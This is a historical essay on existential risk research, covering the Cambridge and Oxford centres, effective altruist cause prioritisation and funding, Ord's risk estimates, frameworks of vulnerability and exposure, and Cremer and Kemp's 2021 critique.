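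The centre grew quickly once the Templeton World Charity Foundation agreed to fund a three-year project on extreme technological risk, starting in October 2015. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), the team went from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh left Oxford to run it full time. The first recruits were Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google, Yang Liu, a logician working on decision theory for advanced AI, and Bonnie Wintle, who studied how to spot new threats early. They were followed by Catherine Rhodes, who worked on biotechnology governance, Julius Weitzdörfer, who came from law, and SJ Beard, who came from population ethics and later became a historian of the field. Tatsuya Amano was due to join them and work on environmental catastrophe.

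Philosophy and social science were prominent at first because the early grants paid for them. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to hire more scientists later. By early 2020 the centre had taken on a geoscientist who had built video games about volcanic risk and a molecular biologist who worked on policy. It also had funding for 2019 to 2024 from the Isaac Newton Trust and other donors.

### What Cambridge wanted

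Price used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. His definition depends on where the danger comes from, whereas Bostrom's depends on what humanity would lose. Price's definition therefore excludes an asteroid that kills everyone, and also a peaceful society that never reaches technological maturity. He left out asteroids and volcanoes, without denying that they could kill us, because scientists had studied them comparatively well and because he thought they were arguably the smaller danger.

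In practice the centre's range was wider than this. Under Rees's influence it soon took in climate change, and its staff later developed ways to classify catastrophes by the systems they would damage. Rees's background was different from Bostrom's. He had been involved with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and with the Pugwash Conferences in the 1980s, and he wanted Cambridge to use its standing to help governments with large questions. Tallinn said at an anniversary panel that the three founders had wanted different things: a centre close to the British government, one that made the subject more influential in the world, and one for deep academic research (CSER, 2021). The centre tried to do all three. For example, it helped found a parliamentary group for future generations, and its research contributed to a campaign for a Future Generations Bill.

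A 2015 seminar on bird flu shows how the centre brought scientists in. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, argued that an accidental release was unlikely but could kill more than a billion people. He calculated that each year of this work in a single laboratory caused the equivalent of at least 2,000 deaths, which corresponds to a two-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills a billion. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who co-wrote one of the original studies, replied that governments need to know which mutations matter before they spend millions on antiviral drugs or on culling poultry. Lipsitch's estimate is an expected value, like Bostrom's, but he counted only deaths in a pandemic and left out future generations.

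Even so, the two universities' centres shared staff and bid for grants together, and both worked on the control of advanced AI. In 2016 Cambridge set up a sister institution for AI, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Beard and Torres list the Cambridge centre among those that effective altruists helped to found. Ó hÉigeartaigh's updates partly support this. He thanked effective altruists for advice, volunteering and help with recruitment, but the founders and their contacts did most of the early work.

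Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which began in the United States in 2014 and combines research grants with public campaigns about powerful technologies. In 2018 the philosopher Hilary Greaves established the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. She had worked on the philosophy of physics but changed fields to have more effect on the world. The institute used philosophy and economics to study how to do the most good, including whether anyone can predictably improve the distant future.

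### How effective altruists chose their causes

Peter Singer had argued that we are as obliged to help a stranger 10,000 miles away as someone drowning in a lake in front of us. Toby Ord, inspired by Singer and Parfit, decided to give away a significant part of his income. So many people asked him about doing the same that he co-founded a society, Giving What We Can. Some of its members later applied Singer's reasoning to time as well as distance, which led them to longtermism.

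Nick Beckstead made the fullest case for this in his doctoral thesis. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* gives one of his estimates. It assumes that humanity has at least a one per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a one per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least ten billion years. Almost all of that comes from an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000, so people who distrust arguments based on small chances of huge gains will distrust this estimate too.

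A large future does not tell a donor which danger to work on. For that, effective altruists ask how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how far extra effort would help) and how neglected it is. Beard and Torres credit the framework to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation set up by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its users often write it as a product:

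good done per dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources per dollar)

The factors stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The units cancel, so the product is an estimate of what an extra dollar achieves.

In this example, a donor has $10 million to give to AI safety or climate change, and each one per cent rise in resources solves 0.01 per cent of either problem. The spending figures in the table are round numbers invented to show how the method works.

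| | AI safety | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending (assumed) | $50 million | $500 billion |
| Rise in resources from $10 million | 20% | 0.002% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.2% | 0.00002% |

The donation solves a share of the AI problem 10,000 times as large as the share of climate change it would solve. The donor should prefer climate change only if it is 10,000 times as important or that much easier to make progress on. A donor can therefore accept that climate change is the more probable disaster and still give to AI safety. Beard and Torres say that effective altruists used similar reasoning to conclude that catastrophic biological risks needed more resources, because earlier researchers in the field had paid them little attention.

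How neglected a problem looks depends heavily on where one draws its boundary. Most climate spending goes on power stations, flood defences and the like, and very little on the chance of a civilisation-ending climate catastrophe. If research on that chance also received $50 million a year, AI would no longer look more neglected. Biosecurity did well partly because its supporters drew a narrow boundary, counting the scarce work on the worst pandemics and leaving out the rest of public health, which is enormous. Either a narrow or a wide boundary is defensible, but a fair comparison has to use the same kind for each problem.

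Tractability is also harder to estimate than the table implies. Engineers know how to build solar panels, but nobody in the 2010s knew whether more money would make a superintelligent machine safe. People who use the method give AI a lower number to account for this, but they have to guess how low it should be.

In a version of the neglectedness argument, the Cambridge panel said its researchers had once doubted that they could add much on climate change, a crowded field in which they were "a small fish in a very large pond". By 2021 their work on investment and fossil fuel production had made them more confident. Rees wanted much more research on a neglected part of the field, the outcomes that had perhaps less than a five per cent chance of happening but might be twenty times worse than the expected ones.

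### The donors

Before 2012, the Oxford institute's main support had come from James Martin's gift. From 2012, new money came mostly from people who had made fortunes in technology. Cremer and Kemp listed some of it in a footnote to their December 2021 paper, and the list is a useful starting point for later arguments about whether donors shape research. The table combines their figures with Open Philanthropy's records and an entry from *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a page on the EA Forum, an effective altruist website.

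| Date | Donor | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Cremer and Kemp |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Oxford institute, biosecurity | $115,652 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Oxford institute, general support | $1,995,425 | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Oxford institute, AI, biosecurity and training | $12,250,810 | Open Philanthropy |
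| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington | $55 million | Cremer and Kemp |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Oxford institute, research scholars | $1,586,224 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Oxford institute, research scholars | $3,121,861 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, with others | Future of Life Institute, AI safety programme | $25 million | Cremer and Kemp |
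| By June 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Cambridge centre | over $200,000 | EA Forum |

Buterin created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Tallinn has been the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the last entry is largely his money. When a reader asked why the Cambridge founders didn't pay for their own centre, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned that Tallinn also supported the Oxford institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy made several smaller grants to the Future of Life Institute from August 2015, including a $100,000 grant listed by Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

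Open Philanthropy's full list has eight grants to the Oxford institute, totalling $20.4 million. Cremer and Kemp wrote that it had given over $14 million, which is too low. They seem to have missed the later grants, since those of 2016, 2017 and 2018 add up to $14.4 million.

The July 2018 grant changed the scale of the Oxford institute. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of the university's philosophy faculty. Over three years the institute could receive about ten times what Martin's money had provided between 2006 and 2012. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, names the investigator as Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who wrote the fullest defence of longtermism. He was thus judging applications from the institute where the field began. This shows that donors and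 scholars were closely connected, but not whether the connection changed anybody's conclusions.

Cremer and Kemp counted Open Philanthropy's funding to all recipients up to 1 December 2021. They found $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks, which adds up to $332 million. They warned that not all the AI money was for existential risks.

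Those sums now look small. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, reports its recent commitments in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the total Cremer and Kemp counted. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

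Adding the $196 million to the commitments for 2024, 2025 and August 2026 gives a rough minimum of nearly $1.07 billion for AI. The true total is higher, because this sum leaves out 2022, 2023 and the other months of 2026. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, put the funder's total for biosecurity at more than $260 million.

A cause should become less neglected as it receives more money. In the earlier example, $10 million increased the resources for AI safety by 20 per cent, but against yearly spending of $1 billion the same gift adds only one per cent. Coefficient Giving instead argues for more spending on grounds of urgency. It says that transformative AI may come within a few years and that organisations need time to grow, so money is worth more now than later.

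### One in six

Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. It also gives a figure for each source of risk.

| Source | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
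| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 for each of the three |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

If the risks are independent, their combined risk is about 18 per cent. Ord's total of one in six is about 17 per cent, so it agrees with its parts, allowing for rounding. AI makes up more than half of the sum of the risks. On these figures AI is 100 times as important as climate change, which in the earlier example would raise its advantage per dollar from 10,000 times to a million times.

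Ord had more evidence for some of his estimates than for others. He put natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century, which is consistent with a typical mammal species lasting around a million years, or 10,000 centuries. There is no such record for AI. In an interview when the book appeared, Ord explained his 10 per cent figure for AI as a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that we then lose control of our future. He based the first number partly on surveys of AI researchers and the second on his own judgement. His estimates also took into account the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks.

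He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI alone, that means a range from one in 30 to three in ten. With the other rows unchanged, the total would lie between about 12 and 36 per cent. People quote the single figure of one in six far more often than the warning, and that figure does not show how much the total depends on a judgement about one technology.

Ord's one in six includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, though readers can easily mistake it for the chance that everyone dies. Billions of people could still be alive after some of these catastrophes. Ord would count a future in which machines took permanent control and kept a human population, for example. His estimate for extinction alone must therefore be lower, but it can't be worked out from the total. The 19 per cent median from the 2008 poll that Bostrom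 cited was for extinction, so the two similar numbers measure different things.

Some of Ord's colleagues in Cambridge were uneasy about how the field used such numbers. A paper summarised in CSER's report for early 2020 reviewed the methods behind estimates of existential hazards. It found that no single method was best and that people in the field often repeated estimates from poor applications of a method when better ones existed. The criticism applies less to Ord, who stated his uncertainty openly, than to people who repeat his total without that uncertainty.

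Ord returned to the subject in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emissions scenarios had become less likely and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds. He thought the nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI, he described some developments that raised the risk and others that lowered it. He did not update his one-in-six estimate of the total risk.

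### Ten thousand abstracts

Bostrom had complained that scholars wrote more about dung flies than about human extinction. By 2020 Gorm Shackelford and colleagues at Cambridge were complaining of an "overwhelming volume" of relevant research. Both complaints could be right, because few papers had human extinction as their subject but many papers about volcanoes, crops, viruses or computer security were relevant to it. Most of the researchers who wrote those papers had never heard of existential risk studies.

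Shackelford's team wanted to make systematic reviews possible. In a systematic review, researchers set rules in advance for which studies to include and apply them to everything a search finds, so that they can't just pick the papers they like. This requires reading thousands of titles and abstracts first. The team divided this work among volunteers and automated part of it with machine learning to produce The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), an online bibliography that updates every month.

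According to the paper's abstract, which CSER reprinted, 51 participants screened 10,001 abstracts in the first ten months, or about 196 each if they split the work equally with no overlap. Sharing the work made it manageable, but it also meant that dozens of people had to decide what counts as relevant to existential risk, a term the field's founders defined in different ways. An algorithm trained on such decisions will also learn their inconsistencies and blind spots. Shackelford and colleagues said that several challenges remained before reviewers could use these methods in a systematic review.

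## 2014 to 2020: from single hazards to vulnerable systems

Shackelford's volunteers had to judge whether a paper about crops or volcanoes was relevant to human extinction. Lists of hazards are little help with this, because some include volcanoes but they leave out the harvests that would fail after an eruption and the grain stores that might keep people alive. From 2014, several researchers began to study these systems directly and ask how they could fail.

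Scholars had practical reasons for shifting their attention from single hazards to vulnerable systems. Several hazards can do harm in the same way, so someone who studies each one separately may overlook a defence that works against all of them. One hazard can also make another worse. And a list of hazards can only include those that somebody has thought of. Beard and Torres quote a remark by Sandberg, Ćirković and Jason Matheny that scientists had discovered supervolcanism only in the previous 25 years, so other natural hazards might still be unknown. A country that stores a year's food has some protection against any hazard that ruins harvests, even an unknown one.

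### Planetary boundaries and human thresholds

The risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, a year before the Cambridge centre began. In 2012 he spent a few weeks at a research institute in Kyoto at the invitation of the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh. Baum (2014) recalls in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* that during the visit he and Handoh found a way to combine two lines of research on global threats.

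One line of research was the "planetary boundaries" framework, which came from scholars at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. The Earth's systems may have thresholds beyond which they shift into a different and more dangerous state. Scientists don't know exactly where these thresholds are, so they set the boundaries at a safe distance from them. The thresholds are in nature, and the framework is vague about what crossing them would do to people. The other line, research on global catastrophic risk, dealt with harm to people but was vague about how much harm makes a catastrophe.

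Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, proposed a boundary for human systems alongside the environmental one. Crossing the human threshold could cause abrupt or irreversible harm, and might leave a much smaller and poorer population or none at all. They also treated both thresholds as probabilistic, so that researchers estimate how the chance of crossing one rises as pressure on a system grows.

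Baum and Handoh's example was phosphorus, which farmers use as fertiliser. When it washes into lakes and seas it feeds algae, which can use up the oxygen that other life needs. Suppose a certain amount of pollution has a 50 per cent chance of pushing the environment past its threshold, and that there is then a 2 per cent chance of humanity crossing its own. The chance of a human catastrophe by this route is 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the second is the hard one to estimate. They thought phosphorus could do great harm to nature without causing a catastrophe for humanity. They left open, as an important research question, whether crossing an environmental boundary leads to crossing the human one.

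Few people have built on the framework. Beard and Torres call it important but underdeveloped, and say researchers have applied it only informally. A later article, *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, found that the two literatures still tended not to engage with each other. *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, a paper from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), does bring them together. It describes four possible worlds, in which catastrophic risk is high or low and humanity has or hasn't crossed the planetary boundaries. But it takes each combination as a starting point, so it doesn't settle how far one leads to the other.

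### Systems, spread and failed defences

In 2018, six researchers at the Cambridge centre, including Avin, Wintle and Rees, published a broader scheme in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*. It divides a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. In the paper's example, an asteroid hits the Earth because nobody has the technology to deflect it. The impact throws up dust, which spreads through the air and blocks sunlight for so long that the global food system fails.

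"Classifying global catastrophic risks" (2018) defines a critical system as one whose disturbance, beyond some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. It sorts these systems into seven levels, each dependent on those below it. The lowest level is physical conditions, such as a tolerable temperature. Above it are biogeochemical systems such as the water and carbon cycles, then cells, anatomy, whole organisms and ecosystems. The top level is "sociotechnological" and includes food supply, health care, security and utilities. People lived without modern farming for most of their history, but in far smaller numbers.

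A crop failure in one region becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads the harm. Natural processes such as winds and ocean currents can do this, as can human networks such as air travel and the internet. Avin and colleagues also list "replicators", which are copied as they spread. These include viruses, computer worms, and ideas such as instructions for making a pathogen at home. The mechanisms can work together, as when a virus multiplies in its hosts and crosses the world by plane.

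Prevention can fail at four levels: individuals may think only about the short term, people who need to work together may not trust each other, institutions may have bad incentives, and countries may fail to coordinate. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan as an example of institutional failure, since the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

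They use pandemics to show why the failures matter. A new virus might emerge because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory accidentally released it. Either way, it could attack the same organs and spread through the same airports, but better monitoring of animal diseases would not have prevented the accident.

Avin and colleagues applied the first two parts of the scheme to eight scenarios, from an asteroid impact to weaponised AI, and counted how many could damage each system through each mechanism. They left out the failures because including them would have split each scenario into many smaller ones. They also hoped researchers would use the scheme to find the right experts for a given danger, and to look for dangers in combinations of system and mechanism that nobody had examined. According to the editors' note in a 2024 reprint of the paper,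 much of the centre's research has relied on the scheme. This shows that the scheme was useful in Cambridge, where its authors worked, but not that it has uncovered a new danger.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, objected that researchers often describe an existential risk as a single event with a direct path to disaster. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas studied disaster law and policy at the University of Copenhagen, and had presented their work at a Cambridge conference in 2016. They took a formula from disaster studies:

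existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake is a hazard. It becomes a disaster when people live in the earthquake zone (exposure) in buildings that collapse (vulnerability). The risk is zero if any of the three is zero, so the same earthquake in an empty desert kills nobody. Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to disaster research for effective altruists, warns readers not to put numbers into formulas that combine these terms. The formulas are meant to show what a risk consists of and where someone could intervene.

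Liu and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities by how they come about, with help from legal ideas of responsibility:

| Vulnerability | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | From being human | People need food, water and air almost continuously |
| Passive | By omission | Nobody has built a defence against asteroids |
| Active | By negligence | A solar flare could knock out centralised power grids |
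| Intentional | On purpose | States keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

Liu and colleagues divided the passive and active kinds of vulnerability further, into weaknesses of infrastructure, institutions and culture. Nuclear deterrence is an example of the intentional kind, because it needs some chance that the weapons will go off. They quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who said that if the probability were zero the weapons "would not deter anybody".

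People can also choose to be exposed to a hazard. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, although the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. People have good reasons to stay in such places, including their history and livelihoods. Liu and colleagues don't criticise them for staying, but argue that people and societies often decide on grounds other than survival, apparently at every level of government, and that this is a problem when the risk is existential.

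They also feared that success against one hazard could make people complacent. A government that has paid for faster vaccine production may think it has dealt with the danger and so put off harder reforms. Some remedies also create new dangers. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but a totalitarian government could use it to find its opponents. Liu and colleagues admit that attempts to reduce vulnerability can backfire in this way too.

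Researchers from the Oxford institute were also moving beyond lists. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Sandberg sorted defences against extinction into prevention, response once an event has begun, and resilience if the response fails. Bostrom wrote about a different kind of vulnerability in civilisation. He imagined technologies that would let small groups cause mass destruction, or give powerful states a reason to strike first. He argued that they would be so dangerous because the world has little capacity for preventive policing or global governance.

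Beard and Torres object that Bostrom named his vulnerabilities after imagined technologies, such as "easy nukes", and so kept the hazard at the centre. This is only partly fair, since his account also includes weak global governance, a feature of society that Liu and colleagues list as a vulnerability too. The larger difference is that Bostrom was interested in weaknesses that a future invention would expose, while Liu and colleagues included many that already exist.

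### An eruption that cuts harvests

A volcanic super-eruption throws out about 1,000 cubic kilometres of ash and rock. Particles spread through the upper atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests can fail for several years. Most of the deaths could come from famine in countries far from the volcano. The obvious policies, watching volcanoes for warning signs and moving people who live nearby, would do little to prevent that famine. Someone working from a list of hazards would probably not spend long on super-eruptions, because Bostrom left them off his 2002 list and nobody knows how to stop one.

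In the Cambridge scheme, a volcanic eruption threatens a critical system, the food supply, and the damage spreads through the air. An asteroid impact or a nuclear war could harm people in the same way. Following David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, Avin and colleagues therefore suggest preparing to produce food without sunlight, for example by growing mushrooms on dead wood. These preparations might not be worth the cost for volcanoes alone, but they would also help after a nuclear war. Ord later judged nuclear war ten times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as all natural hazards together, so most of the benefit might come from being prepared for nuclear war.

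Avin and colleagues caution that a policy that helps against several dangers isn't necessarily a priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

The Copenhagen scheme leads to some of the same policies by different reasoning. Liu and colleagues list the lack of a supervolcano warning system and the lack of public money for alternative foods as passive vulnerabilities. They also identify vulnerabilities that people have created, which studying volcanoes would not reveal. Farmers around the world increasingly grow the same few staple crops, diets have come to depend on them, and distrust of governments can undermine the response to a disaster.

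A simple calculation shows how much the weakness can matter. Suppose an eruption cuts the world's harvests by a third for three years, a loss of 12 months' food. Stores cover 4 months. Eating grain that would have gone to animals adds 15 per cent of normal supply, or 5.4 months' worth over the three years, which leaves the world 2.6 months short. If foods that need no sunlight supply another 10 per cent, they add 3.6 months' worth and close the gap. Whether the same eruption causes a shortage therefore depends on what people did before it.

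Even then, people could starve, because countries with enough grain might ban exports and poor families might not be able to afford the food on sale. An agreement to keep trading food could therefore save more lives than another month of stored food. The table shows how each approach applies to this case.

| Policy | List of hazards | Avin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring volcanoes | Obvious | A way to limit the damage | Fills a gap in infrastructure |
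| Food that needs no sunlight | Easy to miss | Also helps after asteroids and nuclear war | Fills a gap in public investment |
| Agreement to keep food trade open | Easy to miss | Prevents a failure of coordination | Strengthens weak global institutions |
| Greater variety of crops and diets | Easy to miss | Protects the food system, though not singled out | Reduces a vulnerability that people created |

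The boundaries between the categories are loose. Liu and colleagues say that people are exposed to supervolcanoes because they live on Earth, which nobody can change. Beard and Torres, explaining the same scheme, treat the loss of sunlight as the exposure, so growing food that needs no sunlight would reduce it. Liu and colleagues would count the same policy as reducing vulnerability. The label doesn't affect how useful the policy is, but two researchers measuring exposure separately would get different answers.

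### "Sexy" and "unsexy" risks

The volcano case involves a sudden event, but the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann wanted the field to take slow harms seriously as well. Her *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019) contrasted "sexy" risks, which researchers like to study, with "unsexy" ones, which they neglect. Beard and Torres set out her three pairs of contrasting features.

| | "Sexy" risks | "Unsexy" risks |
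|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Neat: it is clear which disciplines should study them | Messy: they need many disciplines and fit no single institution |
| Timing | Sudden, over hours or a few years | Gradual, so people get used to the damage |
| Main driver | Technology | Behaviour and attitudes |
| Examples | Hostile AI, asteroid impacts, pandemics | Soil loss, overfishing, shortage of fresh water |

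According to Cooke, technology can be either the cause of a "sexy" risk or its only solution. Asteroids, though natural, fit the second case because people imagine deflecting them with a rocket. Kuhlemann thought such stories appealed to researchers partly because they flatter human ingenuity.

Soil loss shows how a slow harm can escape attention. Suppose that erosion lowers a region's yields by half a per cent a year. Farmers would hardly notice, because the weather changes the harvest by much more. After 50 years yields would be about 22 per cent lower, but few farmers would remember what the land used to produce. Fertiliser might hide some of the damage until it became scarce or expensive. By then the soil could not be restored quickly, because it forms very slowly.

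Kuhlemann gave an ethical reason for including such harms too. She rejected the view that extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents future lives, and focused on the harm to people who would live through a catastrophe. She saw no great moral gap between a disaster that kills everyone and one that kills most people. "Unsexy" risks are highly likely to cause disasters short of extinction, so on this view they deserve much more attention than they would get from someone who counts 10⁵² possible lives.

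Kuhlemann called overpopulation the "most unsexy and pervasive" of all global catastrophic risks. Cooke reports that the vast majority of scholars of global catastrophic risk don't take this claim seriously, though he cites no survey. Liu and colleagues partly support her by listing social norms that favour high fertility and unsustainable population growth among their cultural vulnerabilities. But the damage people do depends on what they eat, how they farm and how much they consume, as well as on how many of them there are, and Kuhlemann herself names economic growth as a driver alongside population.

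Beard and Torres note that she campaigns on population issues, and that some of the early books warning about population growth were full of racial prejudice. She sees people's resistance to regulation of their individual freedoms as one obstacle to action, but governments that regulated childbearing have sometimes forced people to be sterilised. Her case for studying soil loss doesn't depend on these views. A researcher can accept that gradual damage gets too little attention and still think that overpopulation is the wrong diagnosis.

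These authors were not a separate camp. Kuhlemann's article appeared in *Foresight*'s Volume 21 Issue 1 alongside a paper on the long-term future of civilisation that she wrote with Baum, Maas, Hanson, Sandberg and others. Sandberg later co-wrote *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* with Cambridge researchers, including Arnscheidt and Beard.

### Can slow harms end humanity?

A sceptic can accept all these categories and still doubt that slow or combined harms could end humanity. Avin and colleagues count how many scenarios might damage a system, but they don't estimate how likely any of them is. Liu and colleagues multiply three factors without giving a value for any of them. When a state collapses, many of its people usually survive under some other arrangement. To cause extinction, a harm would have to reach everyone, including subsistence farmers and remote islanders who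 depend little on world trade. If anything that weakens a society counts, existential risk studies could cover most of social science, with no way to tell which problems belong in it.

How much this matters depends on what each author set out to show. It matters least for Kuhlemann, who thinks a disaster short of extinction is nearly as bad. Avin and colleagues wrote about global catastrophic risk, so they need only show that a large share of humanity could die. Liu and colleagues have to show the most, because they broadly accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid and dispute only how humanity might reach them.

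Liu and colleagues reply that a small shock can destroy a society that is already fragile, so the hazard need not be existential. They draw on historical studies of collapse and quote the historian Niall Ferguson, who compares a civilisation to a sandcastle that falls when one more grain lands on it. Past collapses were limited because other societies lay beyond their reach. Today most people belong to one connected economy, and Liu and colleagues fear that a collapse that would once have stayed local could become global.

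The argument makes a global collapse more believable, but it doesn't show that a collapse would lead to extinction. Connections between countries also protect people, because a country whose harvest fails can buy food from one whose harvest was good. The historical examples are uncertain too. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island as a society that destroyed its environment and then itself, but some archaeologists dispute that account.

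A more modest version of the reply is that slow harms can raise the risk of extinction even if they could not kill everyone by themselves. Cooke reports that many researchers now ask how much something adds to the total risk, rather than whether it is an extinction risk. Suppose that the chance of a pandemic killing everyone is one in 1,000 while governments function, and one in 100 after a global collapse. If slow harms create a 10 per cent chance of such a collapse, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 1.9 in 1,000, nearly double what it would be without them. Ord's idea of a "risk factor" works in the same way, so this version needn't divide the field.

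The disagreement is then about how likely slow harms are to cause a global collapse, and how much a collapse would raise the chance of extinction or of never recovering. History can help researchers estimate the likelihood of collapse, provided they study societies that survived as well as those that fell. Every society has weaknesses, so researchers who study only collapses will always find a weakness that seems to explain them.

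Large eruptions can help test whether hazards or existing weaknesses matter more, because one eruption can affect many societies in the same few years. After Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in 1815, harvests failed the following year in parts of Europe, Asia and North America. Researchers could compare places that lost a similar share of their crops. Liu and colleagues are right to focus on existing weaknesses if grain stores, trade and the quality of government predict the deaths and unrest better than the size of the loss does. If the size of the loss is the better predictor, hazards deserve most of the attention. After 2020, Kemp and others took up the history of collapse, including in "Climate Endgame", a paper on extreme climate change.

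Such comparisons can't show what would happen if every region failed at once. That requires models of food and trade checked against real shocks, such as the rice export bans of 2007 and 2008. It is even harder to show that collapse would lead to extinction, because survivors of past collapses could trade with neighbours or move elsewhere. Anyone claiming that a slow harm could end humanity would have to explain how the last self-sufficient communities die, or why their descendants could never rebuild.

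## 2021: Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field

The new work on vulnerable societies gave the field more methods but did not replace Bostrom's concept of existential risk. By May 2021, Liu and colleagues' paper on vulnerability and exposure had 24 citations, while Bostrom's two papers on the definition of existential risk had more than a thousand. Cremer and Kemp, who counted the citations, called the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers were much older. But they saw no coherent alternative to the field's founding outlook, which they thought unrepresentative, poorly suited to assessing risk and possibly dangerous.

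Cremer and Kemp posted "Democratising Risk" online on 28 December 2021. Both were researchers at the field's own institutes, and they called the study of global catastrophes vital and wanted it done better. They republished the paper, with small changes, in an anthology in September 2024.

### Three pillars and an ideal type

Cremer and Kemp called the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. On this view, a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, particularly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling. Failing to realise that value would be an existential catastrophe, so we have an overwhelming duty to avoid it, even through exceptional actions.

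People can reject the conclusion by giving up one of the beliefs. For example, someone who doubts that posthuman lives would be better than ours has less reason to regret a society that stays human. Someone else might accept the whole picture of the future but still think certain acts are wrong however much is at stake.

Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single author has to match exactly. They compare it to capitalism, which we can discuss in general although it varies between countries. They see its influence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which did not come out until 2022.

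An ideal type is useful for working out how a set of beliefs fits together, but it can't show that a particular scholar holds them. Beard and Torres describe many effective altruists as having no prior commitment to a posthuman future, and Bostrom offered reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp say that their criticisms apply to a work only as far as it relies on the belief they are criticizing, so readers have to check each criticism against a particular scholar's work.

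### Who shares these values?

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of beliefs. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a subset of utilitarians, who are a subset of consequentialists, so their share must be smaller. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association. About 90 per cent of those who replied were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

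The first figure shows that total utilitarianism was a minority view among philosophers, but no rival theory had a majority either. It does not cover the general public. The second covers only people who join a transhumanist organisation, and many others might want to live to 200 without joining one. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

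In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), which Cremer and Kemp cite, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 183 Americans for their views on human extinction. About 78 per cent thought it would be bad. On average, respondents leaned towards thinking that funding for preventing it was more important than funding for other areas of government, such as education and health care.

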